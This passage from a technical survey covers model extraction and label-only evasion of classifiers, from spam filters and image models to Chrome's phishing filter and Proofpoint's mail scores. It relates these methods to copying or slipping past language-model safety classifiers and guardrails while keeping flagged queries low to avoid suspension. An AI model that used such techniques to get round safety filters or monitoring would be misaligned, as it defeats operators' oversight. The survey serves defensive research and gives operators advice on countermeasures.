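All four copies agreed with the originals on every tested input. The Amazon attacks cost 7 and 15 cents. The census model took more queries partly because Amazon sorted numbers into ranges before passing them to the model, so the attackers first had to find where each range began and ended.

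### When the service rounds or withholds the score

An obvious defence is to return less precise scores. If the toy detector rounded its scores to two decimal places, the attacker would see 0.05, 0.18 and 0.08. Solving the same equations would give weights of 1.43 and 0.50 and a constant of −2.94. These values are slightly wrong but good enough for most messages.

Experiments by Tramèr and colleagues gave similar results. For logistic regression with several classes, rounding the scores to four or five decimal places had no effect on the attack. Rounding to two or three made the copies worse, but they were still far better than copies made without any scores. Rounding protected some decision trees better, because leaves with different scores could have the same score after rounding, which made them harder to tell apart.

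A service can also withhold scores and return only labels. The best general method Tramèr and colleagues found for copying a model from labels starts with querying random inputs and training a copy on the answers. The attacker then queries the inputs about which the copy is least certain, retrains the copy with the new answers added, and repeats these two steps.

| Type of model | Average queries with scores | Average queries with labels only | Agreement of the label-only copy |
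|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | 41 | 827 | over 99% |
| Logistic regression, several classes | 260 | 26,000 | over 99.9% |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 5,410 | 108,200 | about 99% |

Withholding the scores made copying a model roughly 20 to 100 times as expensive. That might deter someone who only wants to save on fees, and Tramèr and colleagues doubted that copying a neural network would still be worthwhile. They thought someone trying to evade an intrusion detector might well accept the higher cost.

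### Agreement, mistakes included

The attacker's purpose determines what counts as a good copy. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) distinguish accuracy, which is how often the copy gives the right answer, from fidelity, which is how often it gives the same answer as the original, even when the original is wrong.

Someone who wants free predictions would prefer a copy without the original's mistakes, but an evader is looking for those mistakes. If a spam filter fails to recognise spam written as poetry, a more accurate copy would flag the poems, and the spammer would drop the idea without learning that it works on the real filter. The copy can also err the other way, by passing messages that the real filter will stop.

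A high overall rate of agreement can hide errors of both kinds. If 1% of ordinary messages score close to the threshold, a copy could be wrong about all of them and still agree with the original 99% of the time. An evader who wants to change a message as little as possible will produce one that scores close to the threshold. Tramèr and colleagues saw signs of this problem in their label-only attacks on models with several classes. The copies agreed with the originals more often on realistic test data than on random inputs, apparently because the realistic data lay far from the boundaries.

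Jagielski and colleagues measured how closely a trained copy can match its original in a very favourable case, where the attacker has the original's training data. Their models sorted small pictures of clothing into ten types.

| Inputs | Agreement, different random choices in training | Agreement, same random choices |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test pictures | 93.4% | 93.7% |
| Pictures altered to fool the original | 67.1% | 73.6% |
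| Random noise | 60.2% | 65.7% |

Training a neural network involves chance, such as in the random starting weights and the order of the training examples. Even with both fixed, small differences in how graphics chips carry out the arithmetic were enough to make the models diverge. Where the training data don't determine the answer, it depends on chance, so the copy can easily give a different answer from the original.

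To avoid this limit, Jagielski and colleagues solved for the weights directly, as in the logistic regression attack. Their method worked on networks with one hidden layer and needed the raw numerical output at very high precision. For networks of up to 50,000 parameters, the copies agreed with the originals on all 10,000 test images.

### Substitute models and transfer

A much rougher copy can also be useful to an evader. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), the attacker trains a substitute model on made-up inputs that the target has labelled, alters inputs until they fool the substitute, and then sends them to the target. The paper reports that this fooled a classifier hosted by MetaMind 84% of the time. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports rates of 96% and 89% for models hosted by Amazon and Google, using labels for 800 inputs. Tramèr and colleagues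 point out that these substitutes were meant to agree with the target only about 80% of the time.

This works because an input that fools one model tends to fool another, a property called transfer. Two models trained for the same task tend to respond to the same features, so a change that lowers one model's score will often lower the other's. The attacker can therefore learn which changes help even if the copy's boundary is slightly off.

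The toy spam detector shows why this works and how it can fail. Suppose the attacker has a rough copy with weights of 1.2 for links and 0.6 for exclamation marks, and a constant of −3.8. Like the original, the copy flags a message when the total is above zero.

| Message | Total on the copy | Total on the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 link, 5 exclamation marks | 0.4 (flagged) | 1.0 (flagged) |
| 1 link, 4 exclamation marks | −0.2 (passed) | 0.5 (flagged) |
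| No links, 5 exclamation marks | −0.8 (passed) | −0.5 (passed) |

Removing one exclamation mark gets the message just past the copy, but the original still flags it. If the attacker removes the link instead, the message gets far enough past the copy that it also gets past the original. An attacker with a rough copy can therefore make up for its errors by changing the input more than the copy requires, though this is harder if the changes also spoil the message.

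Transfer is less certain than these success rates may suggest. About one in six altered inputs failed against MetaMind. The researchers had also created the target models in their own accounts. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) distinguishes the Google service in these tests, which trained models on a customer's data, from Google's ready-made image classifier, which the company had trained on large amounts of its own data.

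Attacks that work on a copy are more likely to work on the original when the copy is more faithful. When Jagielski and colleagues altered images to fool their nearly exact copies, every image that fooled a copy also fooled the original. This reliability matters more when failed attempts have consequences, for example if an AI company suspends accounts after repeated flags.

### How much labels alone can reveal

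Cryptographers have since studied whether an attacker can recover a neural network's exact weights from labels alone. Most of this work concerns networks in which each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no neuron switches between the two, the network behaves like a linear classifier and its decision boundary is flat, so the boundary bends only where a neuron switches.

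An attacker who sees only labels can follow the boundary to where it bends by testing points on either side of it. With enough bends caused by the same neuron, the attacker can work out its weights, except for their overall scale and sign. The scale doesn't matter, because the next layer can compensate for it, but finding the sign takes a further step. The attacker then moves on to the next layer.

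*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) presented the first attack of this general kind, which had to guess the signs and so took exponential time. Its experiments on networks with more than one hidden layer used at most four hidden neurons. Later that year, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues found how to recover the signs in polynomial time (*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, 2024). They tested their method on an image classifier with 832 hidden neurons and 935,370 parameters.

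The attack was less practical than that number makes it sound. Carlini and colleagues attacked each layer assuming they already had perfect copies of the earlier ones. They also used the network's internals to speed up some steps, and left out the time needed to work out which bends belonged to the same neuron, which they thought would take weeks. In *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) cut this sorting step for 2,000 bends from an estimated 847 hours to about a minute. Using only labels, they recovered the weights, up to sign, of two full layers and part of a third in a network with 64 neurons per layer.

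In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) were the first to copy trained networks of several layers from start to finish using only labels. Their networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each, or about 14,000 parameters in total. The copies agreed with the originals on 98.5% to 100% of random inputs. The smaller networks took about 5 billion queries each, and the larger ones about 106 billion. At the price Amazon charged in 2016, 5 billion queries would cost around half a million dollars.

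Deeper networks are especially hard to copy. In an earlier paper, *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), the same three researchers showed that some neurons almost never switch, and that observing a switch becomes exponentially harder in deeper networks. They found a way to recover the missing weights from later layers instead. Depth is an obstacle even when the attacker sees numerical outputs. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) reports recovering at least 93% of the weights that matter in each deeper layer of a network with eight hidden layers, but it assumes the attacker already knows all the earlier layers.

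These attacks also assume that the attacker knows the network's architecture and can adjust every input by tiny amounts. Someone sending text to a language-model classifier can't make such small changes, because there are no intermediate values between one word and the next. The results therefore don't show that anyone can recover a safety classifier's weights from its refusals.

### Small classifiers, and whether an attacker needs a copy

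Other things being equal, a small model is easier to copy exactly. When Jagielski and colleagues attacked networks with one hidden layer, copying a model with 12,500 parameters took about 150,000 queries, and copying one with 100,000 parameters took about 1.2 million.

Small models can still be very hard to copy in full. Jagielski and colleagues prove that a network with $3k$ hidden neurons can behave unusually on only a fraction $p^{-k}$ of its possible inputs, where $p$ is the number of values each input feature can take. With 256 values per feature, as in ordinary digital images, a network with nine hidden neurons can behave unusually on only one input in 16.8 million. In the worst case, an attacker has to try on the order of that many inputs to find the unusual behaviour.

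For a rough copy, the number of queries needed depends less on the number of parameters than on how complicated the model's decisions are. Jagielski and colleagues used about 140,000 queries to train a useful imitation of an image classifier with 193 million parameters, about as many as they needed to copy their 12,500-parameter network exactly.

A front-end classifier usually has a much simpler task than the model behind it. It only sorts requests into a few groups, while a copy of the large model would have to write good answers to all of them. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) covers copying only part of such a model, and the simplest defence it proposes is to remove a setting that lets customers make particular words more or less likely. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack* (2025), Yao, Xia and colleagues approximated the decisions of guardrails on commercial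 language models from their responses.

A linear probe has as few unknowns per input as a logistic regression. But even if the service returns exact scores, an outsider can't write down the equations for those unknowns without seeing the activations that the probe takes as input.

Attackers often don't need a copy of the model. Tramèr and colleagues note that theory and experiments suggest copying a model is harder than evading it. Even for linear classifiers, where Lowd and Meek's method works by recovering the weights, Nelson and colleagues found that searching directly for an evasion takes fewer queries.

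Copying a model saves queries when the attacker has many uses for the copy. Tramèr and colleagues give an example from a different kind of attack, which reconstructs the faces a face-recognition model was trained on. Attacking the model directly took about 20,600 queries per face, or around 800,000 for all 40 people it could recognise. Copying the model took 41,216 queries, about twice as many as the direct attack needed for one face but a twentieth as many as it needed for all 40. They could then reconstruct all 40 faces from the copy.

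An attacker who wants one answer from an AI system has little reason to copy its classifier before trying to evade it, and a universal jailbreak would let them reuse one success without a copy. A copy is more useful to an attacker who needs to get many different requests through, or who expects the operator to notice a long search. Jagielski and colleagues point out that an attacker can choose all the queries for training a copy in advance, which gets around defences that look for the pattern of a search. Returning less information with each answer weakens this kind of attack, so withholding scores is still worthwhile.

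## Image classifiers that return only a label

Withholding scores makes a classifier harder to copy. Research on image recognition has shown that it protects against evasion less than it seems to, even though an attacker who sees only labels can't tell whether a change has helped until the label flips.

In these experiments, the attacker starts with a picture that the classifier labels correctly, such as a photo of a cat, and looks for an almost identical picture that gets a different label. A colour picture is a list of numbers, three for each pixel, and an attacker can change every number a little without anyone noticing. If the classifier returned scores, the attacker could adjust the numbers and watch the score for "cat" fall. When it returns only a label, nearly every small change still gets "cat", so the attacker learns almost nothing.

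### The Boundary Attack

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, got around this by starting from the other side. Their attacker begins with an image that the classifier already gets wrong, however different it is from the original. Random noise will usually do. The attacker then repeats three steps:

1. Take a small random step sideways, which changes the image but keeps it at the same distance from the original.
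2. If the label is still wrong, take a small step towards the original.
3. Keep the new image if its label is still wrong. Otherwise go back and try another random step.

The image gradually comes to look like the original without crossing back over the decision boundary. The attacker adjusts the step size along the way. Most boundaries look flat close up, and about half of all sideways steps from a flat boundary should leave the image misclassified. If far fewer do, the steps are too long. The search ends when the steps towards the original have shrunk to almost nothing.

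A picture with only two pixels is enough to show how this works. Let $x$ and $y$ be the changes to their brightness, with the original at (0, 0). The classifier returns "cat" whenever $x+2y$ is less than 10. The attacker has reached (10, 0), which is on the boundary and 10 units from the original. A sideways step to (9.95, 1) gives a total of 11.95, so the label is still wrong, and the attacker can move straight toward the original until reaching the boundary at a distance of about 8.4. A step the other way, to (9.95, −1), gives 7.95, so the classifier returns "cat" and the attacker discards the step. More steps like these lead the attacker to (2, 4), the closest point on the boundary, at a distance of 4.47.

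Brendel and colleagues tested the attack on handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour pictures (CIFAR-10) and photographs (ImageNet). On ResNet-50, a standard network for classifying photographs, the typical change was about 0.03% of the brightness range per pixel. One leading attack with full access to the network's internals needed slightly larger changes, and another needed slightly smaller ones. So hiding everything except the label hardly affected how small the attacker could eventually make the change.

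Returning only a label did affect the number of queries an attack needed. The Boundary Attack used about 1.2 million queries per image to converge, although the changes became invisible long before that. In one example, the attacker started with a photo of a Dalmatian and gradually altered it to resemble a photo of a cat. After about 10,000 queries, people would see only a cat, but the network still labelled the image "Dalmatian".

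The Boundary Attack also worked on defensive distillation, a defence that trains a network so that its scores barely respond to small changes in the input. Distillation had stopped attacks that follow the scores, but it doesn't move the boundary much. On the handwritten digits, the attack needed only slightly larger changes than it did without the defence. Brendel and colleagues also fooled two commercial models from Clarifai, which recognise brands and celebrities, without using the scores that the service returned. These models were harder to fool, and some of the altered pictures had slightly noticeable noise.

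### HopSkipJump

The Boundary Attack wastes queries because it makes no use of the steps it discards. In the two-pixel example, the failed step to (9.95, −1) was as informative as the successful one because it showed which direction to avoid. In *HopSkipJumpAttack*, Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) designed an attack that uses both kinds of answer. Each round has three stages.

The attacker first finds the boundary by binary search. They test the image halfway between the current misclassified image and the original, keep the half in which the label changes, and repeat. Ten queries locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the starting distance.

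Next comes the direction. At the boundary point $x_t$, the attacker tries $B$ tiny changes of equal size $\delta$ in random directions $u_1,\dots,u_B$, and computes

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\phi(x_t+\delta u_b)\,u_b$$

where $\phi$ is +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if the classifier gives the original label. The sum adds the directions that lead away from the original label and subtracts the ones that lead back to it. Their random parts mostly cancel out, and what remains points roughly straight across the boundary. (In practice, the attacker subtracts the average of $\phi$ from each answer first, which reduces the error when the point isn't exactly on the boundary.) The attack uses 100 random changes at first and more in later rounds.

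Finally, the attacker takes a long step in this direction, into the region where the label is wrong. The step in round $t$ is $1/\sqrt{t}$ times the current distance from the original, and the attacker halves it if the resulting label is right. A new binary search towards the original then finds a closer point on the boundary.

In the two-pixel example, suppose the attacker starts at (12, 0) and, to keep the arithmetic simple, tests eight evenly spaced directions instead of random ones. Four produce a wrong label and four produce "cat". The formula gives a direction of 67.5 degrees, and the true direction is 63.4 degrees.

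| Stage | Position | Distance from the original |
|---|---|---|
| First binary search | (10.00, 0.00) | 10.00 |
| First step | (13.83, 9.24) | 16.63 |
| Second binary search | (4.28, 2.86) | 5.15 |
| Second step | (5.67, 6.22) | 8.42 |
| Third binary search | (3.13, 3.43) | 4.65 |

The attacker uses 48 queries in total: ten for each binary search, eight for each direction and one to check each step. The attacker is then within 4% of the shortest possible distance.

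Real pictures are much less forgiving. The photographs in these tests had 150,528 numbers each, and 100 yes-or-no answers can't say much about a direction in that many dimensions. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, give an approximate formula for how well the estimate lines up with the true direction:

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos]\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\dfrac{d-1}{n\,\alpha^2}}}$$

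Here $d$ is the number of dimensions, $n$ is the number of queries, and $\alpha^2$ is about 0.64 for a point on the boundary of a classifier with noiseless answers. A cosine of 1 means a perfect estimate. With 100 queries on a photograph, the cosine is about 0.02, so the estimate is almost at right angles to the true direction. That is still about eight times better than a typical random guess, and a random guess would also point the wrong way half the time. Each step of the attack helps only slightly, so it makes progress by taking many of them.

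Chen and colleagues compared the two attacks on the three collections above and on CIFAR-100, which has more categories. Converted to brightness levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255, the median changes to photographs were:

| Queries per image | Boundary Attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24.2 levels | 6.4 levels |
| 5,000 | 21.0 levels | 1.5 levels |
| 20,000 | 1.8 levels | 0.6 levels |

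When any wrong label would do, HopSkipJump needed a smaller change to the image after 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack did after 20,000. Forcing one particular wrong label was much harder, and HopSkipJump still needed a change of about 7 levels after 20,000 queries. The easier task is the relevant one for a safety filter, because the attacker only needs the filter to return "not flagged".

### Fewer queries still

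Later attacks save queries by assuming more about what a successful change looks like. RayS, from 2020, changes every pixel value by the same amount and searches only over which values go up or down, flipping large blocks before small ones. A later attack, ADBA, saves queries by comparing two candidate patterns instead of measuring each one's distance to the boundary.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, improved the starting point by choosing the first pattern from the picture's statistics, which takes no queries. Their attack then flips regions that follow the shapes in that pattern. They attacked ResNet-50 on 200 photographs, allowing changes of up to 5% of the brightness range, or about 13 levels.

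| Attack | Success within 50 queries | Within 100 | Within 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 6.0% | 15.0% | 20.5% |
| RayS | 16.5% | 25.0% | 89.5% |
| ADBA | 22.5% | 49.5% | 93.5% |
| Liu and colleagues | 55.0% | 66.0% | 97.5% |

The figures in the HopSkipJump row look too low. In this test the attack succeeded on only 21% of photographs with 5,000 queries, but Chen and colleagues found that the same number of queries reduced the change needed to about a third of this limit for half of their photographs. The comparison with RayS and ADBA is probably a better guide to recent progress.

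Liu and colleagues also attacked four commercial image-labelling services, run by Imagga, Google, Tencent and Baidu. Their successful attacks took about 10 to 20 queries, while ADBA needed tens or hundreds. Other researchers have kept improving the older approach of estimating a direction. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) reports a method that is more query-efficient than 13 earlier attacks. One version of the method also uses information from substitute models.

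These counts can't be compared directly with the 1.2 million queries of the first Boundary Attack, because that attack ran until it could hardly improve the image. An attacker who accepts a faintly visible change can stop much sooner. Even so, a method that once needed thousands of queries for a passable result now often needs fewer than a hundred.

### When a flagged query costs more

All these comparisons count every query equally. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that this is the wrong measure for a classifier that guards something. Nobody minds if a user uploads a thousand holiday photos to a social network. If the network's filter flags ten of them as pornographic, the user may lose the account. They therefore propose measuring an attack by

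$$\text{cost}=Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0+Q_{\text{flagged}}\,c_{\text{flagged}}$$

where $Q_{\text{total}}$ is the number of queries, $Q_{\text{flagged}}$ is how many of them the classifier flags, $c_0$ is the small cost of sending any query, and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the much larger extra cost of a flag.

The usual attacks do poorly by this measure. They follow the classifier's boundary and keep crossing it, and in these tests at least half of the queries landed on the flagged side. For the Boundary Attack the share was 84%. RayS needed few queries overall, but 74% of them were flagged. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) considers a platform that suspends an account after ten violations. If half of an attacker's posts break the rules, the account is suspended after about 20 posts.

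Binary search is one cause of flagged queries, because each query has about an even chance of landing on the flagged side. Debenedetti and colleagues replaced it with a method from the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which you can drop an egg without breaking it. With only one egg, you must start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time. Similarly, an attacker can start from an image that passes and move towards the original in tiny steps until the first flag, which marks the boundary.

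Suppose there are 10,000 possible positions for the boundary. Binary search finds it in about 14 queries, of which about 7 are flagged. Going one position at a time takes up to 10,000 queries, but only one is flagged. As a compromise, the attacker can move 100 positions at a time until the first flag, then return to the last position that passed and continue one position at a time. That takes at most about 200 queries and two flags.

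This changes which attack is best. OPT, an early attack that measures the distance to the boundary in many random directions, used the most queries of any attack in the comparison, but the new search can measure each distance with a single flagged query. Each flagged query in HopSkipJump's direction estimate gives only about two bits of information. The table shows the typical number of queries needed to reduce the average change to about 7 brightness levels or less on ImageNet. A query counted as flagged if the classifier gave the original label.

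| Attack | Flagged queries | Unflagged queries |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | 4,975 | 4,756 |
| Boundary Attack | 3,843 | 712 |
| HopSkipJump | 953 | 799 |
| OPT with one-way searches | 686 | about 1.7 million |
| HopSkipJump with one-way searches and OPT's estimate | about 610 | about 1.1 million |

The redesigned OPT moves from last place to ahead of the original HopSkipJump, but only if unflagged queries count for almost nothing. Redesigning HopSkipJump saves about 340 flags but adds more than a million other queries, so by these figures it is worthwhile only if a flag hurts the attacker at least 3,300 times as much as an ordinary query. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate from the published rules of Facebook and Twitter that the real ratio is between 1,000 and 10,000. They conclude that attacks of this kind may not be worthwhile against real security systems.

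RayS offered a much better trade-off between flagged and unflagged queries. It limits the largest change to any pixel value, so its results aren't comparable with those in the table. With a limit of 8 brightness levels, HopSkipJump needed 1,789 flagged queries and RayS needed 244. One-way searches reduced RayS's flagged queries to about 103 but raised its unflagged queries from 84 to about 290. A version that used the two-stage search and stopped it early needed fewer queries of both kinds than the original RayS.

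They also tried RayS on a commercial detector of sexual images. It was harder to evade than the research models, probably because it accepted only ordinary image files, which store brightness in whole levels. The original RayS took 225 queries, 172 of them flagged, and the redesigned one took 311 queries, 79 of them flagged. The changes to the pictures, of up to 32 levels, were noticeable, but people could still see what the pictures showed. If a platform restricted each account after seven violations, the attacker would need 12 accounts with the redesigned attack instead of 25 with the original.

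*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) objects that even a few hundred flagged queries give defenders plenty of warning. Salmani and colleagues argue that a million unflagged uploads would also run into limits. Their attack works for any weighting of flagged against unflagged queries. If a flagged query counts $c$ times as much as an unflagged one, each step of the search goes only $1/(c+1)$ of the way across the remaining interval, starting from the unflagged side. With $c=1$ this is ordinary binary search, and larger values of $c$ make flags less likely. They also estimate the direction of the boundary with fewer flags by sampling around a point slightly inside the unflagged region and giving the rare flagged answers more weight. When a flagged query counted 100 or 1,000 times as much as an unflagged one, this alone reduced the size of the final change to the image by about 40% for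 the same weighted query total.

This work is useful to operators because they partly control $c_{\text{flagged}}$. They can't easily change the shape of the boundary, but they can decide what happens to an account after its fifth flag. As with charging for refusals, stricter penalties are easier to justify when the classifier has few false positives. Operators can also look for streams of similar queries, whether or not those queries are flagged.

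### Random and noisy answers

Another defence is to give some wrong answers at random, which Lowd and Meek thought would do little for spam filters.

Against HopSkipJump this works surprisingly well at first. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues flipped one answer in 20 on handwritten digits, and the changes that the attack needed became almost four times as large. Binary search is especially fragile, because one wrong answer can send the rest of the search into the wrong half. With 5% of answers flipped, the chance of at least one error in ten queries is

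$$1-0.95^{10}\approx 0.40$$

The attacker can ask each question three times and take the majority answer. The majority is then wrong only 0.7% of the time, and the chance of an error somewhere in the search falls to about 7%. In the experiment, asking three times undid most of the damage.

Estimating a direction is less fragile, since it already averages many answers. If the classifier flips a share $\epsilon$ of its answers, correct answers still outnumber wrong ones, but the average signal shrinks by a factor of $1-2\epsilon$. The formula from Simon-Gabriel and colleagues implies that the attacker can make up for this by multiplying the number of queries by

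$$\frac{1}{(1-2\epsilon)^2}$$

| Answers flipped | Queries for an equally good direction estimate | Repeats for a majority vote that is right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 times as many | 3 |
| 10% | 1.6 times as many | 5 |
| 25% | 4 times as many | 19 |
| 40% | 25 times as many | about 130 |

Only very heavy noise greatly increases the number of queries the attack needs. An operator who flips a quarter of all answers makes the attacker use four times as many queries to estimate the direction, but also flags a quarter of harmless requests. If each flag brings an account closer to suspension, the extra queries may matter. But the operator could get a similar effect by suspending accounts four times as quickly, without giving anyone wrong answers.

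Repeating every query equally often is wasteful, because some parts of the search are noisier than others. PopSkipJump, an attack by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, estimates the noise as it runs and adds queries only where they help. With 5% of answers flipped, it got as close to the original image as HopSkipJump does without noise, using about a third more queries than HopSkipJump used under the same noise. It also got just as close against several published defences that randomly crop the image, add noise to it, or switch off parts of the network. These defences did increase the number of queries it needed, which could reach a million at the highest noise levels.

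Another drawback of randomness is that an attacker can get through by resubmitting the same input. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until their parents give in. If a classifier catches a particular input with probability $p$ each time, it catches all of $N$ identical submissions with probability $p^N$. When $p$ is 95%, the attacker has a better than even chance of getting through within 14 attempts, without learning anything about the boundary. A classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input would catch every attempt if it caught the first.

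Lucas and colleagues tested a defence that adds random noise to many copies of a picture and takes a vote on the label. With fresh noise for every query, its accuracy kept falling as the attacker resubmitted the same pictures. With the same noise every time, resubmitting them did not help the attacker. A different defence was weaker with fixed noise against an attacker with access to its internals, correctly classifying 67% of attacked pictures instead of 88%. Rotating among three fixed noise patterns recovered the lost accuracy.

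*ADS-C* (2026), a defence against copying, also makes its noise depend only on the input, so averaging repeated answers doesn't help the attacker. But the classifier then always gets the same inputs wrong, and an honest user who sends one of them can't fix the problem by trying again. Fixed noise also does little against direction estimates, because each randomly changed picture has its own noise and the errors can still cancel out. Repeating queries is worse for someone copying the classifier, because *CREDIT* (2026) finds that repeats leave fewer queries for different inputs, which a good copy needs.

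### What changes with text

The attacks on images depend on changing an input by any small amount, which an attacker can't do with text. Binary search requires an input halfway between two others, which always exists for pictures but not, in the same sense, for sentences. Adding a little random noise to every word at once produces gibberish. The formula for the direction of the boundary has no direct equivalent for text, because an attacker can't average words as they would pixel changes.

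Researchers studying label-only attacks on text classifiers usually replace words with synonyms, so they have to search through combinations of replacements. A text with 20 replaceable words and 10 synonyms for each has $11^{20}$ possible versions, or about $7\times10^{20}$, and an attacker can test only a tiny fraction of them. Changing one word can also alter the effect of changing another. *HQA-Attack* (Liu, 2024) says that earlier methods of this kind used many queries and could get stuck on poor solutions.

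It is also harder to judge how much a text has changed than how much an image has. An image looks the same to people if no pixel value changes by more than a few brightness levels, but adding a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a paragraph. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) combines four measures to judge an altered text: how close its meaning is to the original's according to another model, how many words have changed, whether it has new grammatical errors, and how natural a language model rates it. All four are approximations, and a text can score well on them without saying quite what the original said.

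These requirements make sense when the aim is to fool a classifier with text that a person would read normally. As with the spam filter theory's measure of cost, they fit requests to an AI system less well, because the wording can be ugly but the model behind the classifier has to understand it. Someone attacking an AI system has to read the answer to learn whether the query was useful, while an image attack succeeds as soon as the label changes.

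We therefore can't infer much from the image query counts about how many queries a language-model classifier would withstand. Salmani and colleagues suggest that their cost-aware search could help with attacks on language models, but they also say this is harder because text is discrete. The argument about flagged queries carries over more easily, because for both images and text it depends on whether the operator notices flags, connects them to one person, and acts on them before the search is finished.

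## Phishing, email and antivirus filters attacked in the field

Security companies deployed small classifiers long before AI companies did, and researchers have broken several of them. Three well-documented cases involve a web browser, an email filter and an antivirus program. In each case, the attackers had more information than a yes-or-no answer.

### Chrome's phishing filter

Phishing pages imitate the login pages of banks, email providers and other companies to collect passwords. In 2016, Google's Chrome browser checked for them by first comparing a page's address with a list of known phishing sites. If the address wasn't on the list, a small classifier inside the browser scored the page between 0 and 1. If the score was 0.5 or higher, Chrome sent the address to Google's servers, which could analyse the page more thoroughly before Chrome blocked it. If the score was lower, Chrome showed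 the page without contacting the servers.

The classifier and the servers formed a cascade, and its first stage ran on the user's own computer. Anyone could download Chrome and study the classifier without sending Google a single query. Liang, Su and colleagues did this in *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* (2016). They found a logistic regression with 2,130 weighted rules:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=W_1+\sum_{i=2}^{2130} W_i\prod_j V_{ij}$$

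Here $p$ is the page's score and $W_i$ is the weight of rule $i$. Each rule uses up to four features, such as a phrase in the text or something in the address, and $V_{ij}$ is a number from 0 to 1 measuring how strongly the page has feature $j$. Because the formula multiplies these numbers, a rule has no effect on the score if any of its features is missing.

Liang and colleagues could read the weights from the computer's memory. Google had hidden the features by storing only their hashes, codes that are easy to compute from a text but practically impossible to reverse. Hashing gives little protection to text that someone can guess. The researchers hashed large collections of words and web addresses, looked for matches, and recovered 815 of the 1,009 features within hours.

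| | All rules | 100 strongest signs of phishing | 100 strongest signs of a legitimate page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully recovered | 1,807 | 66 | 77 |
| Partly recovered | 196 | 20 | 21 |
| Not recovered | 127 | 14 | 2 |

They then used what they had learned to disguise 100 recent phishing pages, and all 100 got past the latest version of Chrome. Adding innocent features to a page's underlying structure was enough in every case, and took 2.2 additions on average and six at most. Removing suspicious features also worked on all 100 pages.

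One page imitating Chase Bank originally scored 0.9986, which corresponds to a total of only 6.6 in the formula above. Adding six phrases lowered the total by about 7.5, an average of 1.25 each, and the score fell to 0.28.

Chrome would still have blocked any of these pages once Google had added it to the list of known addresses, but the classifier was there to catch pages too new for the list. Google's servers might have recognised some of the disguised pages, but Chrome never requested a check. The first section described this weakness of cascades, and here it affected a product with more than a billion users.

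Liang and colleagues report no response from Google. They doubt that closing or scrambling the code would do more than slow an attacker down, since the classifier would still run on a machine the attacker controls.

Google later added another classifier, which looks at a small screenshot of the page. In *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* (2023), Miao, Feng and colleagues found that the 2016 technique still worked on the old classifier. To attack the new one, they extracted it from the browser and computed gradients, which show how much changing each pixel raises or lowers the score. They altered 135 real phishing pages that the screenshot classifier had caught, and it then missed all of them. Altering each page took an average of 11 minutes on an ordinary computer.

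The alterations were hard to see. In a test, 23 computer science students correctly pointed out alterations on 34% of the altered pages but also reported alterations on 33% of the untouched ones.

This result is a little further from real conditions than the 2016 one, because Miao and colleagues used a modified copy of the browser on their own machines and measured evasion of the screenshot classifier alone. A real phisher would have to get one page past both classifiers. Simple defences also helped. After training on 50 of the altered pages, the classifier caught the other 85, and blurring out fine detail let it catch 92 of the 135 without retraining. Neither test included an attacker who knew about the defence.

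### Proofpoint's scores in returned mail

Proofpoint sells email filtering to organisations. Until 2019, senders could sometimes read its filter's scores, though they can't inspect the filter itself as Liang and colleagues did with Chrome's.

The filter wrote its spam scores into each message's header, the technical information that mail programs usually hide. Administrators used the scores to check how the filter had rated a message. But if somebody wrote to an address that didn't exist, a mail server behind the filter might return the message with the scores still attached. The sender then had a number for every input, as customers of the paid prediction services did.

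Researchers at the security firm Silent Break Security collected these scores and trained a substitute model on them. They used the model to find out what made an email score well, and presented the work at the DerbyCon security conference in 2019. The flaw is listed in NVD, the US government's register of vulnerabilities. Its entry, *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, warns that attackers could use such a model to write malicious emails that "receive preferable scores". According to AVID (2023), a database of AI flaws, it is also a case study in MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, an unofficial copy of the ATLAS case, classes it as an exercise, meaning that researchers rather than criminals carried it out.

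Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rates the flaw's severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10, for several reasons. The score that the researchers copied was an intermediate one, which the product didn't use directly to block spam. The engine that produced it wasn't used to detect viruses or malware, and Proofpoint's separate product against targeted attacks wasn't affected. Proofpoint also updated its spam rules every five minutes.

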